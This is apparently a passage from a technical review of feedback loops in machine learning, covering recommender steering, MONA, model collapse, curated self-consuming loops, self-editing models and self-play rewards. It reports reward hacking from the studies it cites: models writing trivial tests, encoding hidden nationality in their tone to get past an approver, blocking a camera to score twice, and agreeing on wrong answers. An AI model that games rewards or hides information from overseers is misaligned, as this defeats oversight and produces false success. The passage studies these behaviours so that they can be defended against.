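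For the simulated news site, the researchers treated users' interests as delicate and changed only the score that population-based training used. They tried three defaults: interests stay as they were at the start, they develop as they would under a random recommender, or each user's preference for their favourite topic grows slightly at every step. All three slowed the drift in interests with little loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time.

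The mix of users changed as fast as before. The researchers deliberately allowed this because they think a site may fairly build loyalty through good service. But the same choice would leave the original news site's incentive in place, since its recommender gains when less predictable readers leave. To remove that incentive, the site would have to treat its audience as delicate too, but then its recommender would get no credit for attracting readers by serving them well.

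The score is also hard to calculate on a real site, because nobody can observe how a reader would respond to one series of articles if a different series had shaped their tastes. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can't identify these quantities beyond effects one step ahead, so a team needs a simulator or further assumptions.

The remedy is safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it rarely do harm. The simulated users' interests aren't stable in this sense. Users become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed their interests somewhat.

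### Penalising shifts in preferences

Carroll and colleagues tested a myopic recommender that still pulled users towards one set of preferences, so here too, removing the incentive did not protect people. In their simulation, users expect future feeds to resemble the current one, and they drift towards tastes that such feeds would satisfy. A recommender can cause this drift just by showing people what they want today.

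Their remedy is to estimate how preferences would have changed without the recommender's influence, then penalise departures from that estimate. They make the estimate with a model of users trained on 7,500 recorded ten-step sessions. The model takes a user's history and outputs probabilities for the user's next preferences. An assumed formula for how people choose turns these into probabilities of choosing each item on offer, and training adjusts the model until those match the recorded choices.

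To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers let it offer items to a simulated user. They sample the user's choice from the model, add that choice to the history and repeat. Running a random recommender this way gives what they call natural preference shifts.

The penalty compares two valuations of each item that a user chooses. One uses the preferences that the user has developed under the recommender, and the other uses the natural ones. If the first is much higher, the recommender has probably changed the user to suit its items. The researchers add a similar comparison with the user's initial preferences. With equal weights, the recommender then maximises the sum of the three valuations in this table:

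| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

For the long-horizon recommender, the penalty reduced engagement by 30%. The higher sum is weak evidence of success, because the recommender trained on that sum. Users' preferences also ended up closer to the natural pattern, which is stronger evidence. The method still worked when the recommender trained only on the learned model of users, with a sum of 15.52, compared with 3.36 for an unpenalised recommender trained the same way.

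The penalty worked better with a long horizon than a short one, presumably because a recommender has to look ahead to avoid a shift that builds up over several steps. A team that makes its recommender myopic and also penalises shifts may therefore lose some of the penalty's benefit.

A penalty leaves the incentive to influence users in place and adds an opposing incentive to keep them near a baseline. If that baseline is only their initial preferences, the recommender is penalized whenever they change their minds. A baseline that includes natural shifts in preferences allows some change, but Carroll and colleagues accept that the penalty will also discourage some harmless shifts.

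*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a similar limit on how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences relative to a baseline. It adds that the right baseline depends on the person's culture and stage of development. When preferences can't be observed, it suggests comparing what people would choose in a fixed situation, which would be easier to measure on a real site.

### Myopic training with separate approval

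A fully myopic agent may be useless at tasks that take several steps. *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), tries to solve this by getting the foresight from an overseer. At each step, the agent maximises its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must give this score without seeing what the action leads to.

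They prove that such an agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It can still gain by influencing the present state, the present reward or the overseer's approval, for example by making a bad action look promising.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then code to pass them. The overseer scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the task they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which bad code could pass. The model was shaping its own later input, much like a recommender that makes its users easier to predict. With MONA, the test-writing step got no credit for the code. The model earned less reward in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

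In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve them using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly. The ordinary model learned to encode nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model didn't, and scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

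The protection depends on keeping outcomes out of the approval score. When the researchers based approval on a frozen model's decision about the rewritten text, the first model learned to influence the frozen one through tone, and the text again carried hidden information about nationality. In a recommender, an approver trained to predict next month's clicks would probably bring the incentive back, though nobody seems to have tested this.

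Good approval is also hard to automate. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) uses a small grid world in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole but can block a camera and score twice. In the original experiment's data, the ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the ideal approval with simple learned classifiers. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Training was hundreds of times shorter than in the original, and an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat, so this result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

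### The same remedies applied to model collapse

None of these remedies changes the sampling and refitting that cause collapse. Xu and colleagues write the loop as

θ_{*t*+1} = *M*(*D*_*t*)

where *D*_*t* is a dataset drawn from model θ_*t* and *M* is the fitting procedure. The formula contains no later reward, so a discount factor has nothing to act on, and the variance shrinks as fast as before.

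Experiments that retrained OPT-125M and StyleGAN2 on generated data also support this. The models degraded even though training had a short horizon, fitting each model to the data in hand, and no outer loop selected models by their later results.

No published experiment seems to have measured how context swapping affects collapse, but the effect can be worked out. Suppose 20 copies of the environment each hold a dataset of model-written text. At each copy, a learner fits a new model to the text, replaces the text with that model's output, and moves to another copy. If every model starts from scratch, it doesn't matter which learner arrives next, so each copy goes through the same cycle of fitting and sampling as it would without swapping and loses variance at the same rate.

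Pooling the text would help because it gives each learner a larger sample. If 20 learners each contribute 100 samples and all train on the whole pool, the chain behaves like one with 2,000 samples per round. After 100 rounds it keeps about 95% of its variance on average, instead of 37%. A single learner that generated 2,000 samples per round would do equally well, so the benefit doesn't depend on any change in credit.

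That calculation assumes that models fit perfectly apart from sampling error. Real models also pass on their own flaws. *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse* (2025) reports that adding more models to a loop can make collapse worse, unless the added models were trained on human data and then kept frozen. A frozen model can't drift with the others, so it probably works as a fixed outside source of data.

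Path-specific objectives do not prevent collapse, because they change only how models are scored. A team could treat the next training set as delicate and score every model as if that set still contained the original human text, but the next model would still train on the generated text. Actually restoring the human text would slow collapse, but it would do so by changing the data, not the incentive.

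### Where a remedy for one problem may worsen the other

No published experiment seems to have measured the following effects, but they follow from how the two problems work.

Scoring candidates on recorded data removes the reward for steering, but most of that data may be model output. Suppose earlier models wrote 90% of the recorded answers and people wrote the rest. One candidate matches 80% of each kind. Another matches 85% of the model-written answers but only 60% of the human ones. The second scores higher overall, 82.5% to 80%, even though it is much worse on the human answers. A live comparison might have exposed the problem, because users can reject wrong answers. It is safer to score candidates on human data recorded before the loop began.

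Approval may also narrow the data. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA agents won't learn good strategies that their overseers can't understand. If the next model trains on the approved outputs, unusual but correct solutions could disappear over several rounds. Rare words disappeared in a similar way when Le kept only the half of a model's samples that the model rated most likely.

Simulating users could also lead to model collapse if a team retrained its user model on choices the model had simulated. Users with rare tastes might then vanish from the simulation, and a preference penalty calculated from it would no longer protect them. This didn't happen in Carroll and colleagues' work because they trained their user model on recorded choices.

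Remedies for collapse can also create an incentive to shape future data. If a team filters generated answers by user ratings, the model can gain by pleasing the raters. If those ratings cover long conversations, it can also gain by changing what the raters want.

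## Handling systems in which both problems occur

Model collapse and steering can both leave a model with narrow outputs. If a team scores a generative model on data from the model's own feedback loop, narrowing also improves the score. An outer loop that selects on that score then favors the same harmful narrowing that collapse causes by accident.

### Why a loop's own data favour narrow models

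Suppose a team rates each version of a language model by its average log loss on text that the same version wrote. If the model gives output *x* the probability p_θ(*x*), the expected loss is

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = E[−log p_θ(*x*)], with *x* drawn from p_θ

This score is the entropy of the model's outputs, which measures how unpredictable they are. A model gets the best possible score, 0, by always writing the same text. Few teams would choose this score on purpose, but a team comes close to using it by testing each version of its model on recent posts from a platform where that version writes most of the posts.

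An example with a normal distribution shows the size of the effect. The original data have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and both models below have the right mean. Losses are in nats, which are based on natural logarithms.

| Model's standard deviation | Loss on its own outputs | Loss on the original data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 2.23 |

Replacing the wide model with the narrow one raises the loss on the existing data by 0.81. But the narrow model produces data that are easier to predict, which lowers its loss by 1.50, so the loss on the loop's own data falls by 0.69 overall.

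The gradient leads to the same result for any model that trains on its own outputs. Its first part is zero because a model is already the best predictor of what it generates, so only the second part is left. For the normal distribution, the second part equals 1 divided by the standard deviation, so gradient descent keeps shrinking the standard deviation.

A model can reach a standard deviation of 0.5 through sampling error alone or with the help of selection for low entropy. With 100 samples per round and an unbiased variance estimate, sampling error alone takes a typical chain there in about 137 rounds. If an outer loop keeps the lowest-entropy model of ten candidates each round, each fitted to its own 100 samples from the last winner, the typical chain gets there in about six rounds. With 10,000 samples per round, the figures are about 14,000 and 63 rounds. The final model is the same in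 both cases, so inspecting it can't tell them apart. Varying the sample size can help, because a hundred times more data slows the process about a hundredfold without selection but only about tenfold with it.

Scoring candidates on the original data reverses the selection pressure, because the narrow model's score of 2.23 is worse than the wide model's 1.42. The outer loop then also counteracts accidental narrowing, although it can only choose among the candidates it has.

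### Loops in which people choose the outputs

People often decide which outputs enter the next dataset. For example, the image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each prompt, and the JourneyDB dataset collects the ones users asked to enlarge. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what such curation does over many rounds.

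In their model, each round produces *K* candidates, and a person picks candidate *x* with a probability proportional to e^{*r*(*x*)}, where *r*(*x*) measures how much people like it. The next model fits the chosen outputs perfectly. When *K* is large, this gives

p_{t+1}(*x*) = p_t(*x*) e^{*r*(*x*)} / (the average of e^*r* over p_t)

Suppose people give sunsets a reward of 1 and everything else 0, and sunsets start at 10% of the outputs. Each round multiplies the odds of a sunset by e, or about 2.72. Sunsets make up 69% of the outputs after three rounds and 94% after five. A smaller *K* slows this down, because no output's share can grow more than *K*-fold in one round.

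The proof that curation maximises the selectors' expected reward is short. Let *r*\* be the highest reward that the first model can reach. Ferbach and colleagues show that the average of e^*r* rises in every round by at least

((*K* − 1)/*K*) × (the variance of e^*r*) / e^{*r*\*}

As long as some outputs are more popular than others, the variance is positive and the average rises. But the average cannot exceed e^{*r*\*}, so its increases have a finite sum and the variance must shrink to zero. Outputs whose reward is close to the maximum gain share, and eventually only they remain.

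Selection removes diversity only among outputs that the selectors value differently. Outputs that tie for the top reward keep their original proportions relative to one another, at least with unlimited data. With finite samples, sampling error would gradually remove the rarer ones.

For large *K*, *t* rounds of curation give the same model as one run of reinforcement learning from human feedback. That method maximises reward minus β times the model's divergence from its starting point, and here β is 1/*t*. Each round of retraining therefore lowers the penalty for diverging from the original model, even though no training step computes a reward. The selectors' tastes stay fixed, so the model improves by satisfying those tastes rather than changing them.

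In an experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Ferbach and colleagues generated 50,000 images per round and kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed a plane, the outputs collapsed to planes within ten rounds. A second reward measured only the classifier's confidence, whatever the class. The mix of classes still became steadily more uneven, because the classifier is more confident about some than others. When two thirds of the training data were real images, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the average reward rose for a while before levelling off.

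### Filters with a narrow view

A filter can narrow the data even when it doesn't reflect anyone's preferences. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) consider a hospital that keeps the synthetic records that most closely match its own few patients. They prove that this filtering drives the variance to zero even when the hospital never discards its old data.

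Accumulating data prevents most loss of variance if the generated samples are added without selection. With 100 samples per round, the growing pool keeps about 98% of its variance on average in the long run. But if each round adds only the half of the generated samples nearest the mean, then for a normal distribution the pool has about 14% of its original variance after ten rounds and 2% after 100. The original records stay in the pool, but their share of it shrinks.

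The decline follows a power law in the number of rounds, so it is fast at first and then slow. Qiao and colleagues suggest that several institutions build a shared reference distribution without exchanging raw records, which reduced the loss of diversity in their experiments. A team that relies on a filter should therefore check which groups the filter's reference data cover, as well as how accurately it rejects bad samples.

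### Several models that train on each other

Curation can also backfire when models exchange data. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, trained two image generators, one for users who like warm colours and one for those who like cool colours. Half of each round's data was real and half curated. They then added 2,000 curated images per round for the warm model, which raised its curated share to 60%. The extra curation improved the warm model's score with its own users when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool model, but worsened the score when that share was higher.

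One reason is that some of the extra images came from the cool model and pulled the wrong way. But feedback between models can reverse the effect even when the curated data point in the right direction. Suppose that extra curation raises a desired feature by 1 and lowers some other feature. The second model trains on the result, and its outputs then take 0.18 off the desired feature, then 0.162, and so on, with each loss 10% smaller than the last. The losses add up to 1.8, so the long-run effect is −0.8. (The researchers' own numerical example has stronger feedback. With their numbers, repeated retraining would move away from the stable point that they analyse, so it is a weaker illustration than it seems.)

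Whether a model collapses also depends on the sources of its training data. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, define collapse as a model's error growing without limit relative to that of a model trained on the same amount of real data. In their theory, this happens to any group of models that train only on each other, and to any model that keeps taking a fixed share of its data from such a group, even if the rest of its data are real.

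The inherited damage can stay small for a long time. In linear regression, a source that supplies 10% of the data passes on about 1% of its squared error. Still, a developer who measures only its own share of human text would miss this damage.

### When users' preferences change too

In the curated loops discussed so far, people's tastes stay the same. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model and its users change each other.

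Each item *x* has a feature vector *f*(*x*) of length 1. A vector *w*_t describes what users like in round *t*, and the reward of an item is the dot product *w*_t · *f*(*x*). Users choose among *K* candidates with probabilities proportional to e^{τ × reward}, where a larger τ means that they more reliably pick their favourite. The platform then trains the next model on a mixture of the chosen outputs and reference data from a fixed real distribution:

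p_{t+1}(*x*) = (1 − η) p_ref(*x*) + η p_t(*x*) *H*_t(*x*)

Here η is the synthetic share, and *H*_t(*x*) is the factor by which users' choices raise or lower the share of *x*. After that, users' preferences move towards the new model's average output:

*w*_{t+1} = (1 − *b*) *w*_t + *b* × (the average of *f*(*x*) over p_{t+1})

The rate *b*, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly people adapt to what they see.

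Suppose there are only two kinds of image, planes and cats, with unrelated features. They start at 50% each, and users slightly prefer planes. With no reference data, a large *K*, τ = 5 and *b* = 0.1, the rules give:

| Round | Share of planes | Liking for planes | Liking for cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 62% | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 86% | 0.35 | 0.14 |
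| 4 | 95% | 0.41 | 0.13 |

With fixed preferences, planes would reach 88% by round 4. The drift in taste speeds up the narrowing, and the narrowing pushes taste further.

Wei and colleagues prove that without reference data, each item has a possible end state in which the model produces only that item and users' preferences match it exactly. If no other item has the same features, the system moves to that end state whenever it starts close enough. Chance events early on can therefore determine which item users end up preferring.

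With enough reference data, there is only one equilibrium, and the system reaches it from any starting point. In the two-image example with 90% balanced reference data, the share of planes always stays between 45% and 55%, and both the outputs and the preferences settle at an even balance.

The proof needs far more reference data than this. Its condition is

η(*L*_p + 2*L*_w) < 1

where *L*_p = 2e^{2τ}(2 + e^{2τ}) and *L*_w = 2τe^{4τ} limit how strongly the chosen outputs react to changes in the model and in preferences. At τ = 1, the synthetic share has to be below about 0.3%. At τ = 5, the value in the main experiments, it has to be below one part in ten billion. The researchers acknowledge that these are worst-case constants, so the theorem shows that a safe mixture exists but gives no useful estimate of it.

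The experiments are more encouraging. Wei and colleagues ran 20 rounds on CIFAR-10, each time generating 10,000 images, selecting 5,000 by simulated preference and fine-tuning on 5,000 in total. With no reference data and users who initially preferred planes, planes rose from about 10% of the outputs to over 95%. When users initially preferred cats, cats dominated instead. With 90% reference data, the classes stayed close to evenly mixed whichever of the two users initially preferred.

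These runs are better evidence about the images than about the users. The adaptation rate was only 0.01, so after 20 rounds the starting preference still had 82% of its weight. In the plane run, users started with the strongest preference for planes that the model allows. The collapse there came mostly from users selecting images according to nearly constant tastes, as in Ferbach and colleagues' experiments.

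The choice of reference data also matters. In another test, the researchers wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks to each make up at least 8% of the outputs, and assumed that real images of these classes were expensive. An even mix of reference images missed this target at a synthetic share of 50% and met it at 20%, at a cost of 65,600 units. A mix designed to protect the four classes met the target at a synthetic share of 67% and cost 44,043 units. But whoever chooses the reference mix also influences what users come to like.

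### Why this is not yet a revealed incentive

Users' preferences change in this system, but training does not reward the model for changing them. Retraining fits the model to a fixed batch of chosen and reference images by maximum likelihood, and that objective does not include the next round's preferences. The system therefore shows auto-induced distributional shift without a revealed incentive.

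The incentive still exists if the platform measures success by how much users like the outputs. In the two-image example, a model that shows both kinds equally ends with an average reward of 0.5, because users come to like each kind moderately, while a model that shows only one kind ends with a reward of 1.

A long enough outer loop would reveal this incentive. Suppose the platform gives several versions their own users for ten rounds and keeps the version with the highest reward at the end. A version that shows only cats starts with a reward of 0.10, compared with 0.15 for the balanced version. After ten rounds of adaptation, its reward is 0.69, compared with 0.38 for the balanced version. The comparison therefore favours versions that accept less approval now to change what people like later. Reinforcement learning that credits each output with approval from later rounds would have the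 same effect.

Reference data would limit how far a version could shift users' preferences, but wouldn't remove the advantage of shifting them in a profitable direction. The platform could instead compare versions using preferences it recorded before any version went live.

### Models that write their own training data

Some systems are rewarded for the training data they write. These systems are meant to influence future data, so the useful questions are what the reward measures and over what period.

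*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) describes SEAL, a method that teaches a language model to write useful training data for itself. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", such as a list of the passage's implications. An inner loop fine-tunes the model on the self-edit, and the updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. An outer loop then trains the original model to write more self-edits like the ones that led to good scores.

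Training on the passage alone gave 33.5% correct answers. Adding the model's own notes raised this to 39.7% before reinforcement learning and 47.0% after two rounds of it, slightly better than with notes by the much larger GPT-4.1. The reward covers one edit, and the questions come from an existing dataset, so the model can increase its reward by changing what it learns from but not by making the test easier.

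When Zweiger and colleagues applied many edits in sequence, accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined, because the reward covered only a short span and did not depend on remembering them. They also suggest that the model could write its own test questions where no outside questions exist. It could then earn more reward by writing easy questions, unless someone else checked them.

Even an outside test becomes less reliable if a loop repeatedly selects on it. In *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model edited its own weights over five generations, and the loop kept an edit only if it beat the current model on a hidden set of questions. Accuracy rose by 2.50 percentage points on that set but by only 1.45 on a separate test set. Some of the difference may be chance, but a gap like this is expected when a loop keeps whichever edits happen to do well on one set. The loop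 accepted one edit that had gained only 0.10 points.

### Task proposers and solvers

In self-play for language models, a proposer writes tasks and a solver attempts them. Often one model does both. A common reward for the proposer is the share of attempts that fail, as long as at least one succeeds. This reward measures how hard a task is for the current solver, but it doesn't measure whether the solver learns from the task.

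The solver's reward can be worse. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested one that needs no correct answers. The solver predicts a program's output 16 times, and the reward for each prediction is the fraction of the 16 that match it. Like low entropy, perfect agreement is easiest to reach by always giving the same answer. If the solver is right 60% of the time and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer, two predictions agree 52% of the time. Always giving that wrong answer would raise agreement to 100%.

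They also tested with and without a gate that admitted a program only if it ran and gave the same output twice. The starting model predicted 14% of outputs correctly. With the gate on, accuracy rose to 67–71%, even with the agreement reward. With the gate off, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward, including one that checked predictions against the program's actual output.

A second experiment separated the causes by using a small artificial language in which every program has one definite output. Without the gate, solvers rewarded for matching the true output stayed near their starting accuracy of 53%, while those with the agreement reward fell to 38% and 18%. In Python, by contrast, the proposer had filled the pool with programs whose outputs varied from run to run, so solvers learned nothing even when rewarded for matching the true output.

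Pu and colleagues conclude that the gate matters more for stability than the reward does. Their results support this for the rewards they tested, but the gate doesn't remove the benefit of agreeing on a wrong answer and may only make that behaviour harder to learn.

The proposer's tasks can also become less varied. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) describes how a proposer without outside correction comes to produce mostly familiar, tidy tasks and few rare, demanding ones. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) finds that this stagnation starts early and that standard measures of word variety miss it. A loss of variety in the solver's answers can affect the proposer too. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), one training method made the solver nearly deterministic, so it solved most tasks either always or never. If the proposer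 is rewarded for tasks that the solver solves only some of the time, few tasks then earn that reward.

*CompassPlay* (2026) tries to reward tasks according to how much the solver learns from them. It compares two gradients, one from training the solver on the proposed task and one from a set of reference problems. If they point in similar directions, a small training step on the task should also lower the loss on the reference problems. When the reference set was 32 fixed mathematics problems that the proposer never saw, this reward beat the difficulty reward by 1.5 percentage points on coding tests and 2.7 on mathematics.

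In a second experiment, on theorem proving, the reference was a theorem in the proposer's prompt. By iteration 75, 96% of eligible proposals were near-copies of that theorem. Under the difficulty reward, copying had fallen below 1% by iteration 40. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying.

SOAR, an earlier method, measures learning directly by training a copy of the solver on the proposed tasks and testing it on reference problems. In *CompassPlay*'s reimplementation, 20 steps of SOAR took 109 GPU-hours, compared with 95 for 200 steps of the gradient method.

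| Reward | What it measures | Span | Main way to exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | Score on outside questions | One edit | Neglecting older knowledge |
| *Recursive Self-Editing* | Score on a hidden set of questions | One generation, repeated | Fitting that particular set |
| Task difficulty | The current solver's failures | The present task | Ambiguous or useless tasks |
| Agreement | How often answers match | The present task | Repeating one wrong answer |
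| *CompassPlay*, hidden reference | Estimated progress on outside problems | One small training step | Neglecting skills that the problems omit |
| *CompassPlay*, visible reference | Estimated progress on a theorem in the prompt | One small training step | Copying the theorem |
| SOAR | Measured progress on reference problems | One short training run | Neglecting skills that the problems omit |

### An order of work

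A team that suspects both problems should first get outside evaluation data that include rare cases. Without such data, it would have to judge every later change by scores that can improve as the system gets worse. The team should use one part of the data to choose between versions and keep the other part out of every selection process. If the system serves people directly, the team should also record users' current preferences, since it can't recover them once they have changed.

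If there is already good evidence that the system is harming users, the team should switch off the suspected outer loop straight away and do the rest afterwards.

The team should fix the data mix next, because changing the credit horizon can't bring back cases that have disappeared from the training data. It should restore any original data that it discarded, add fresh data, and list every model that supplies text, including its suppliers' suppliers. It should also check what its filters reject. For the news site's assistant, this could mean having journalists answer the unusual questions that the assistant handles worst, not just a random sample.

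After improving the data, the team can turn to the credit horizon. It should list every process that selects outputs, tasks, edits or models, including the monthly comparison of assistants, and note what each process measures and how long after the selection the measurement is taken. Where possible, the team should score the candidates on the outside data. If it needs a long-term measure, such as whether readers return, it has to decide which effects on readers should count and exclude the rest.

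Then the team should retest, because a change that addresses one problem can alter the other. Better data may produce a more accurate model that influences users more, and a new filter may give the model something new to exploit. The team can switch fresh data and the outer loop on and off separately, as in the two-by-two example, to see whether either problem remains. The new test has to run for several rounds because readers who left won't return immediately after the training changes.

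Between full tests, the gap between the training reward and independently checked accuracy can give an early warning. When Pu and colleagues let 5% of the faulty programs through their gate, this gap rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on separate test problems showed no clear sign of collapse until they let 40% through.
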